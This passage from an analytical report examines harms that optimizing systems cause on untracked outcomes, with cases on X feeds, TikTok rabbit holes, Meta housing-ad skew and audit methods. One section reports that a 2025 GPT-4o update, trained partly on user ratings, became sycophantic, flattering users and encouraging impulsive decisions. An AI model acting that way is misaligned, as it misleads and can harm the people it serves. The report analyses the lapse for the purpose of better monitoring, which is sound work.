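| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
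| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

The system therefore chose political tweets that people wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the engagement feed increased time on the platform, so a team that tracked only time would have counted the feed as a success.

Asking users what they want would catch that mismatch, but not everything. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by what each person said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan. Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. An operator that monitored satisfaction but did not measure hostility separately would probably have approved that feed.

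The audit covered only one period, and feelings reported just after reading a tweet may fade. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Twitter's tracking status is "not known" because no public evidence shows whether its staff were measuring hostility in the feed.

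### Later experiments on X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

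Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. If a platform switches the algorithm off for a random holdout of existing users and sees no change in their views, the algorithm may still have changed those views earlier. A holdout of new users who have never had the algorithm would be more informative.

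Neither switch significantly affected *affective polarization*, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. But that hostility does seem to change when researchers directly alter how many hostile posts people see. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then showed some people fewer of them and others more. People who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to at least three years of the long-run trend in the US.

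They also found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect is probably small. Their data only weakly support this. The reshare rate was 0.46 percent among people who saw fewer hostile posts, more than a third lower than the control group's 0.74 percent, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

A larger experiment measured the downsides better. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the same election, with 9,386 users. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. On average, the gap between users' feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32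 minutes on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences.

These effects on individuals are small. Stray and colleagues expect larger ones if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who write posts would adapt to what the new system promotes. No experiment on a few thousand volunteers can test that, which is a reason for platforms to track hostility themselves.

Gauthier et al. and Stray et al. both found no effect on wellbeing. But an average over thousands of adults is weak evidence about a small number of teenagers whose feeds fill up with videos about despair.

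### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for such harms. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the *systemic risks* of their service, which include harm to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must also consider how the design of their recommender system affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Neither article prescribes metrics, so each platform largely chooses its own.

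The European Commission began investigating TikTok under the act on February 19, 2024, according to IT-Online. Two years later, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) presented its first findings on the app's design, which concern infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The Commission believes that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users and "disregarded important indicators of compulsive use", such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it.

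"Disregarded" could mean that TikTok never calculated these figures, or that it had them and left them out of its assessment, so the status for compulsive use is "not known". The company must know when each account is active, so it could calculate night-time use at least for minors who gave their real age. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement quoted in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

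In November 2026 the Commission turned to TikTok's main feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more someone interacts with them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button eventually stops working. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

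Both findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover.

In its risk report for 2025, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to some permitted videos can harm wellbeing. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out two weaknesses in how the company measured this. TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also covers dangerous challenges and social comparison, so nobody can tell how it rated rabbit holes. It also supported its "Medium" rating of the remaining risk with counts of videos it had removed for breaking its rules. But its main safeguard spreads out similar videos that stay up, so a count of removals cannot show whether a user still gets five gloomy videos in a row.

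TikTok ran an experiment in which it withheld an earlier version of that safeguard from a control group of 10 percent of its US users, about 15 million people, according to a confidential 2023 company document described in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026). The document, which is under a court seal, calls the decision "a delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics.

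The group included minors. One of them, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in February 2022, less than a month after TikTok's software randomly placed him in it. According to a letter to TikTok from two U.S. senators (2026), the company later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had watched in his last two weeks and found that 73 percent had themes such as sadness or personal struggles. TikTok told Bloomberg that it is "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and invests heavily in detecting and removing harmful content.

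One death cannot show what the feed caused, but comparing the two groups could at least show how much the safeguard reduced exposure to such videos. The senators have asked for that result. A control group is often the best way to learn whether a protection works, but withholding a protection from children needs a much stronger justification than measuring daily use. The size of the group is also hard to defend. By the rule of thumb given earlier for product tests, two groups of 15 million can reveal a change of about 0.2 percent in a metric with a CV of 2, while two groups of 150,000 could still reveal a change of 2 percent.

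TikTok evidently knew that repeated exposure was a risk and acted on it for most users. It is unclear whether the company routinely counted runs of videos on one distressing theme, so the tracking status is also "not known". A good early measure would have been the longest such run each user saw in a week. TikTok would have needed to examine the users with the longest runs, and minors separately, because the average user may see very few such videos.

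US states have pursued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over similar concerns. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced in August a proposed settlement of claims that features of the two platforms drive compulsive use. The privacy group EPIC says the settlement includes five years of independent audits of Meta's compliance, and argues that most of the requirements repeat existing state laws or things Meta already claims to offer. The audits would show whether Meta had made the promised changes, but someone would still have to measure whether teenagers' compulsive use had declined.

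### Who sees housing ads on Facebook

An advertiser can ask Facebook to show a job ad to all adults in a city and still reach mostly men. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues found this kind of skew even when the advertiser had chosen a broad audience. Both an ad's content and its budget affected who saw it.

The skew arises in the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Meta gives each competing ad a total value:

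Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. If the system predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad for truck drivers, the ad will win more auctions for men. An ad with a small budget may also reach mainly men if other advertisers bid more to reach women.

The US Department of Justice sued Meta over housing ads in June 2022 and settled the same month. Meta agreed to build a system to reduce the skew, and in January 2023 the two sides agreed on numerical targets, which the department announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*.

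Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery*, explain the measure, which Meta calls *variance*. It compares each group's share of an ad's *impressions*, or showings, with the share expected from the eligible audience. The expected share is the group's share of all ads shown to that audience in the previous 30 days. If e is the expected share and d the delivered share, then:

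Variance = ½ × the sum of |e − d| over all groups

For example, if men and women should each get 50 percent of the impressions but men get 40 percent and women get 60 percent, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10 percent. Meta gets users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. The table shows the minimum share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit.

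| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 percent | 90.2 percent | 91.7 percent |
| Sex, 5 percent | 78.3 percent | 84.5 percent |
| Estimated race, 10 percent | 80.1 percent | 81.0 percent |
| Estimated race, 5 percent | 56.8 percent | 61.0 percent |

When an ad's actual audience differs from the expected one, Meta's system raises or lowers the bids made on the advertiser's behalf. This monitoring is unusually complete, with a formula, limits, regular reports and outside review by the consulting firm Guidehouse, but the metric has gaps.

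Variance is measured in impressions, not people. Suppose an ad reaches 400 men and 600 women once each, when the expected shares are equal. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the ad to only 500 of the women and twice to 100 of the men. The ad would then reach 100 fewer women and no more men. The targets also give an ad with a thousand impressions as much weight as one with a million, so Meta could meet them while leaving the largest ads uncorrected. The settlement covers all housing ads, and there is no evidence that Meta does this.

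Imana and colleagues ran real ads in pairs of identical campaigns, one with Meta's system and one without it. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. A simpler method, dividing the budget between groups, reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. Guidehouse could not have discovered this, because the figures Meta gives it to check don't include cost.

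The reviewer's fifth report, updated in December 2024, is the latest listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's case page. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Meta still checks the numbers. The tracking status before the 2019 audit is "not known", because the public record does not show whether Facebook was already measuring skew. The status became "measured and acted on" under the settlement.

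### Sycophancy in ChatGPT

A chatbot writes its answers instead of choosing among other people's posts, but its developer can also train it to please users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

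OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers with several *reward signals* and reinforcing those that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the harm may have come from the combination.

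Before launch, the model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test could hardly have exposed the problem, since people often enjoy agreement. None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data.

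The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Monitoring after launch caught the problem fairly quickly, perhaps because the change was obvious to anyone who used the model. A slower drift towards flattery would have been harder to notice.

By OpenAI's own account, the tracking status is "not measured". OpenAI could have run a basic test in which simulated users state false beliefs or describe rash plans, and counted how often the model endorsed them. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems based on testers' judgements alone, even when A/B results look good.

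## How often harm appears on outcomes nobody tracked

OpenAI admitted that it had not measured sycophancy before launch. Few operators make such admissions, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether an operator was tracking the outcome where harm appeared. The table lists 20 cases from the four sectors. It leaves out the Apple Card because the regulator did not confirm a gap between women and men. Some of the harms in the table are alleged, predicted or disputed.

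The "finder" is whoever first produced evidence of the harm, as far as the public record shows. The last column is a judgement, made with hindsight, of whether the operator already had data that would have revealed the harm.

| Sector | Case | Tracking status | Finder | Data already held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Riders' injuries, Meituan and Ele.me | Not known | Journalists | Unclear |
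| Logistics | Boston school start times | Not known | Parents | Yes |
| Logistics | Pace and injuries in Amazon's warehouses | Measured and not acted on | Operator | Yes |
| Logistics | Amazon's same-day delivery areas | Not known | Journalists | Yes, with census data |
| Logistics | Prime delivery in two D.C. ZIP codes | Not known | Public authority | Yes |
| Logistics | Unstable schedules at Gap | Not known | Public authority | Yes |
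| Credit | Upstart's approval gap | Measured and not acted on | Operator | Yes |
| Credit | Earnest's lending models | Not measured (alleged) | Public authority | Yes, with estimates of race |
| Credit | Mortgage rates | Not known | Academics | Yes |
| Pricing | Princeton Review | Not known | Journalists | Yes, with census data |
| Pricing | Instacart's price tests | Not known | Think tank and partners | Yes |
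| Pricing | Uber drivers' hourly pay | Not known | Academics | Yes |
| Pricing | German petrol margins | Not known | Academics | No |
| Pricing | Airbnb hosts' revenue | Not known | Academics | Yes, with estimates of race |
| Recommendation | Angry posts on Facebook | Measured and not acted on | Operator | Yes |
| Recommendation | Hostility on Twitter | Not known | Academics | Partly |
| Recommendation | Compulsive use of TikTok | Not known | Public authority | Yes |
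| Recommendation | Runs of distressing TikTok videos | Not known | Public authority | Yes |
| Recommendation | Housing ads on Facebook, before 2019 | Not known | Academics | Yes |
| Recommendation | Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Not measured | Operator | No |

Of the 20 cases, 15 have the status "not known", three "measured and not acted on" and two "not measured". At least two of the harms therefore arose on untracked outcomes, and the number would be 17 if the outcomes in all the unknown cases were also untracked. That range, 10 to 85 percent, is too wide to be of much use.

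All five known statuses come from inside information that someone leaked, investigators obtained or the operator agreed to make public. No case has the status "measured and acted on", as expected, because an operator that notices a harm early and fixes it has little reason to announce it.

Academics found six of the harms, public authorities five, operators four and journalists three. Parents and a think tank found one each. In 12 cases the operator's own records would probably have been enough to reveal the harm, and in four more the operator would have needed only census data or estimates of race. This suggests that lack of data was rarely the obstacle. It was probably an obstacle more often than these cases suggest, though, because they weren't chosen at random. Harms that leave records are the easiest for outsiders to document, and well-documented cases make the best examples.

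### Rates from product tests

Companies that run A/B tests publish rates of harm. Spotify's *What is a Product Experimentation?* reports that more than 300 teams run over 10,000 experiments a year and roll back 42 percent after guardrail metrics detect a decline. Rydberg's *The Real ROI of Experimentation* (2026) also links the whole 42 percent to problems that guardrails detected. But Rydberg explained that the July 2026 figure also covers changes that failed to help or helped too little to justify the added complexity.

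Spotify's other figures don't show how many of the changes did damage. In the two parts of the company that run about 80 percent of its experiments, roughly 12 percent of experiments are wins and 64 percent produce what Spotify calls learning, meaning a win, a decline or a conclusive finding of no effect. So about 52 percent are either declines or conclusive findings of no effect, but Spotify does not say how many are declines. The share with a real decline is probably below 42 percent.

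Some of the declines may also be false alarms. If a change has no effect but each guardrail has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm anyway, ten guardrails have about a 40 percent chance of raising at least one, according to PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained*. A company can lower that chance by making each test stricter.

Airbnb's older figures are very different. According to InfoQ, its system escalates about 25 changes a month, of which reviewers stop about five and let the other 80 percent launch. PostHog, which sells testing software, says Airbnb runs thousands of experiments a month. If so, the system escalates at most slightly more than 1 percent of them. In one example from PostHog, a team stopped showing a property's house rules at checkout, which raised bookings but lowered guests' review ratings.

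Spotify's rate of harmful changes appears dozens of times higher than Airbnb's, probably because the two companies count different things. Airbnb counts changes that fail any of three checks, one of which tests whether the experiment has enough data, so a flag does not always mean a decline. Spotify counts changes that its teams abandon for any of several reasons.

Neither rate can include an outcome the company does not measure. If a delivery app tightens its deadlines and nobody counts riders' injuries, the company can still count the change as a win even if injuries rise. Rydberg asks other companies what share of their launched features they would have rolled back if they could have detected the declines. Spotify could not answer that question for outcomes outside its guardrails either.

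### Published audits

Outside auditors can examine outcomes that an operator ignores, and two literature reviews have counted their studies. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers and found 62 audits of algorithms in public use. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, found 176 audits published by the end of 2024. They included only audits of systems that the public can use directly, such as search engines and shopping sites.

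| What the audits examined | Bandy | Urman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 25 | 78 |
| Recommendation | 8 | 55 |
| Advertising | 12 | 20 |
| Pricing or e-commerce | 5 | 10 |
| Generative AI | 0 | 13 |
| Other | 12 | 5 |

The last column adds up to more than 176, presumably because a few audits covered more than one kind of system. Neither review has a category for credit or logistics.

Of the 62 audits in Bandy's review, 29 looked for distortion (such as search results that favour one political party), 21 for discrimination, 7 for wrong predictions or classifications, and 5 for improper use of personal data or other people's content. Injuries, pay and sleep do not fit easily into any of these groups.

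Urman and colleagues found that 67 audits examined Google Search and 31 examined YouTube, but only five examined TikTok and two Instagram. A hundred audits covered the United States. Of the 46 that compared groups of people, 38 looked at gender, 17 at race and five at socio-economic position. Ease of access probably explains much of this, because outsiders can query a search engine but cannot download a warehouse's injury records. About half of the audits only collected what a platform showed, without imitating any particular kind of user.

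These reviews count studies rather than harms, and they include studies that found nothing wrong, because Bandy defined an audit as an investigation of "potential problematic behavior". Several audits of political slant in Google's results found only small effects, and one found "virtually no difference" in the partisanship of sources between searches for Democrats and for Republicans.

### Incident databases

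Incident databases collect reports of harm that has already happened. Three of the best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) counted 9,705 entries across the three, 7,027 of them from the OECD. All the entries came from public news reports.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's monitor groups articles that appear within a four-day window, so coverage weeks later can create a second entry for the same event. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used language models to merge duplicates and remove reports in which no harm had occurred, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

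The researchers then asked whether the companies involved had warned investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's filing in force when the incident began with its next one. In half of these incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk in neither filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of these incidents, or 1.7 percent.

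The gap depended on the kind of harm. In 33 percent of incidents where a system broke down, made errors or came under attack, the company never disclosed the relevant risk. For privacy, discrimination, employment, toxic content and unsafe use, the share was between 55 and 64 percent. For disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power, it was 98 percent. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harm to the public rarely gives any one person a claim against the company, so it never becomes a financial risk.

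Risk disclosures don't reliably show which outcomes a company tracked, since it can measure a harm closely and leave it out of its filings, or include it in a general warning and never measure it. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, yet the Senate committee's documents show that the company had studied warehouse injuries in detail. The databases also cover every kind of AI failure, including scams in which a criminal uses the system, so many entries don't involve outcomes that an objective left out.

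### Why these figures give no base rate

The base rate would be the share of untracked outcomes that turn out to be harmful. Calculating it requires knowing how many outcomes someone could have checked and how many of those went wrong. Audits and databases record some of the outcomes that went wrong, but not how many could have been checked.

Auditors also usually choose systems where they suspect a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are harming someone. Auditors pick the 20 that look most suspicious and find harm in 15. Three-quarters of the published audits report harm, although only 5 percent of the systems are harmful. If 500 of the systems were harmful, the auditors could still pick 20 and find harm in 15, and the share of published audits reporting harm would be the same.

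Other gaps lower the count. Developers can keep detailed records of incidents in their own systems, but outsiders cannot analyse them if they stay internal, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. News coverage favours sudden, visible events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms such as growing dependency seldom produce a single event to report. The same is true of compulsive use and a slow fall in drivers' pay.

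*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states that its counts do not estimate how often incidents occur or how risky any vendor is. One research site supplies more of its entries than any other source, and companies with good disclosure programmes are more visible because they publish more. An operator with many known incidents may therefore just be more open than its competitors.

### Auditing at random

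Choosing audit targets at random would keep auditors' suspicions from biasing the estimate. A regulator could start with a register of deployed systems, list the outcomes each might affect, and randomly draw 100 system-outcome pairs. Auditors would measure each outcome, then check whether the operator was already tracking it. If six of the 100 were harmful and untracked, the estimated rate would be 6 percent of all pairs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13 percent. If none were, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. Dividing the number of harmful untracked pairs by the number of untracked pairs, rather than by all 100, would give the base rate defined above.

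Nobody appears to have published such a survey of optimizing systems. Academics could hardly do one alone, because it would need a reasonably complete register and the legal power to see operators' records. It would also cover only the outcomes on the list.

Auditors miss things too. If they find harm in 6 percent of pairs, the true rate may be 6 percent, or it may be 12 percent with half the harms escaping them. Factories have the same difficulty with defects, and one inspector's counts cannot resolve it. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that two inspectors can, if they check the same items independently:

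Defects per item = (first inspector's average count × second inspector's average count) ÷ covariance of their counts

The covariance measures how much the two counts rise and fall together across items. The method doesn't require a record of which defects both inspectors found, so it would help when two audit teams describe harms in different words. It needs a fairly large sample. In a simulation with a true average of ten defects per item, estimates from 100 items had a standard deviation of about 2.5, and estimates from 500 items about 1.

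The formula assumes that every system has the same expected number of defects. If some systems have many more defects than others, both teams' counts will be high for those systems. That raises the covariance and makes the estimate too low.

### Estimating what one operator has missed

A single operator can use *capture-recapture* to estimate how many harms it has missed. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The faults found by two inspectors take the place of the two catches.

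Suppose an operator's monitoring finds 20 harms. An independent audit finds 12, and four of them are among the 20. The audit therefore caught four of 20 known harms, or one in five. If it catches one in five of all harms, its 12 finds imply 60 in total. The general formula, which Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, give, is:

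N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 12 / 4 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harms each method found, and m is the number both found. Together they found 20 + 12 − 4 = 28 different harms, so 32 remain unfound.

The estimate is fragile because the numbers are so small. If the two lists had shared three harms, the total would be 80, and if they had shared five, it would be 48. Chapman's version of the formula, which appears in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. It gives a total of about 54 harms, 26 of them unfound. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same harm. If the monitoring list includes "riders running red lights" and the audit list includes "riders injured at junctions", treating them as one harm or two could change m by one.

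A larger problem is that some harms are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 harms, 20 easy to find and 80 hard.

| | Easy (20) | Hard (80) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring finds | 60 percent, or 12 | 10 percent, or 8 | 20 |
| The audit finds | 30 percent, or 6 | 7.5 percent, or 6 | 12 |
| Both find, on average | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

The operator would see almost the same figures as before and estimate a total of about 57, when the true total is 100. Harms that neither method could detect, such as injuries to bystanders when nobody collects crash reports, do not affect the estimate.

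Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected, and in which the researchers already knew of a set of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports underestimates. Routine monitoring and one audit count as only two inspectors, so an operator should treat 60 as a rough minimum. For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

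The audit also has to be independent of the operator's list. If the auditors read the list first, they will probably confirm many of its entries, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the operator tells them to skip anything already on the list, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Comparing two incident databases would not give the total number of AI incidents, because both rely on the news. At best, their overlap would help estimate how many incidents get reported.

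An estimate of 32 unfound harms also does not show how serious they are or how many people they affect. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) makes a similar objection to counting software defects, since a count does not measure how likely a user is to run into one. The eight harms that only the audit found are probably more useful than the estimate to an operator revising its monitoring set, because they show what kinds of outcome its monitoring tends to miss.

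## Drawing up the candidates and choosing among them

Before launch, an operator has no audit or monitoring results, so it has to work out from the system's design whom the system might harm. It helps to list far more outcomes than anyone could measure and only then pick a few. An operator that lists and picks at the same time will probably leave out outcomes as soon as they look awkward to measure.

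### What each saving uses up

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system raises its objective by taking a shared resource away from outcomes that the objective omits. An operator can start its list of candidates by writing down every way the system could improve its objective, then asking what each one uses up and who would otherwise have had it. The table does this for an invented router, which plans a parcel company's van routes to minimize cost per parcel.

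| How the router cuts costs | What that uses up | Who loses it | Outcomes to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stops per shift | Rest, and time to drive carefully | Drivers | Missed breaks, injuries |
| Leaving slow streets until last | Prompt delivery | People who live there | Lateness by neighbourhood |
| Short cuts and double parking | Road space, quiet and safety | Residents, cyclists and pedestrians | Crashes, blocked lanes |
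| Fewer repeat deliveries | Time | Customers who must collect parcels | Hours spent on collection |

Drivers and pedestrians may never buy anything from the company. To find such people, the operator can follow one parcel from the warehouse to the doorstep and list everyone who handles it, waits for it or is in its way. It should then add the people it declines to serve, which for a lender would be rejected applicants and their families.

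Bystanders are easy to forget. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert et al., 2022) describes Los Gatos, California, where suburban roads became congested partly because routing algorithms recommended a shortcut that could not carry so many cars. The congestion affected residents whether or not they used the software.

The people affected are also worth asking. Uber drivers, for example, asked the Oxford researchers to look at waiting time, which turned out to matter a good deal. Those affected can also describe ways people adapt to a system, such as running red lights, that a list of resources would probably miss.

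### Two methods from safety engineering

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) breaks a system or process into steps and asks how each could go wrong. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants, according to Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. For each failure, the analyst writes down the effect, the cause and how anyone would notice it. The analyst then gives three scores from 1 to 10, where a higher detection score means that the failure is harder to notice, and multiplies them:

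Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose the router leaves no time for a break. An analyst might give this 6 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 9 for detection, because the company's records don't show whether a driver has rested. Their product is 432 out of a possible 1,000. The detection score is useful for untracked outcomes because it raises the priority of failures that nobody would notice.

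FMEA looks for failures, but a router can exhaust its drivers while working exactly as designed. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doesn't require anything to break. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses that matter to each group of people, such as an injured driver, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as drivers working for hours without rest.
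2. Draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. Managers set the router's cost target, the router instructs drivers, and drivers control the vans.
3. Go through each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe. The router might add a stop after a driver has already missed a break.
4. Ask how that could happen. Perhaps the router receives every parcel scan but no information about breaks.

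For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six problems: an action can be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The answer to the fourth step is also a candidate metric, because a feedback line missing from the diagram often points to something nobody measures.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) tried both methods on text-to-image software. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such software. They applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining several models in a product, and using the product. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, and the team identified more than 50 possible failures and hazards in total.

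The team had not seen some of these in the literature. The FMEA showed that a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words used by particular social groups, which could make the product less useful to artists from those groups. The STPA also revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Someone who examined only the finished model would probably have missed that last problem.

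### Harm taxonomies and past incidents

A taxonomy of harms can be used as a checklist to find outcomes the analysis missed. *Farsight* (2024) describes one with 20 categories in five themes, including stereotyping and denying people the chance to describe their own identity. A general list is unlikely to mention injuries from lifting heavy parcels, so an operator also needs the accident records of its own trade.

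Past incidents supply concrete cases, and the most useful ones may involve a similar objective or similar people rather than the same technology. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents. It originally matched them on text and eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the main users. After 21 people tried it, the team added 13 more, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

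A lack of recorded incidents is a poor reason to drop a candidate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats harm trends estimated from incident databases as lower bounds.

### Legal duties, including Article 72

Some outcomes belong on the list because of a legal duty. A law on working hours, for example, may set a threshold as well as an outcome. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act more broadly requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to monitor them after launch under a written plan. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness and many that evaluate workers. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, so a lender that builds its own model has this duty, while one that buys a model has different duties.

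Article 72's start date is not straightforward. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. Those sections now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

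Article 72 is in a different chapter and kept its original date of August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists it as already in force for some Annex I products. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. A regulator probably could not fully enforce the monitoring duty until those sections apply. Systems already on the market by those later dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

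The article does not list the outcomes to monitor. The European Commission was going to impose a standard template for the plan, but the 2026 regulation replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. This gives providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their own organisation, but also to choose a narrow set of outcomes. The Digital Services Act similarly names risks without prescribing metrics. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) points out that Canada's directive on automated decisions in government requires scheduled monitoring to guard against "unintentional outcomes". Departments still have to work out what those outcomes might be.

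The 2026 regulation also permits providers and users of AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on race or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This processing is optional and subject to safeguards. An operator in the EU should therefore not reject a candidate outcome just because measuring it requires such data.

### Oversight metrics in Reward Reports

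Gilbert and colleagues propose recording these decisions in a document called a Reward Report. ("Reward" is the term for an objective in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error.) The report has six sections, on topics ranging from the system's goals to its maintenance, and the operator updates it as the system changes.

One entry is for *oversight metrics*, which are not part of the objective but matter for overseeing the system, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. The designer must explain why each metric is not in the objective and why someone has to monitor it. For missed breaks, the parcel company might write:

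- Why it is not in the objective: the router has no reliable record of breaks, and drivers might log breaks they had not taken.
- Why someone must monitor it: each extra stop may come out of a driver's rest.

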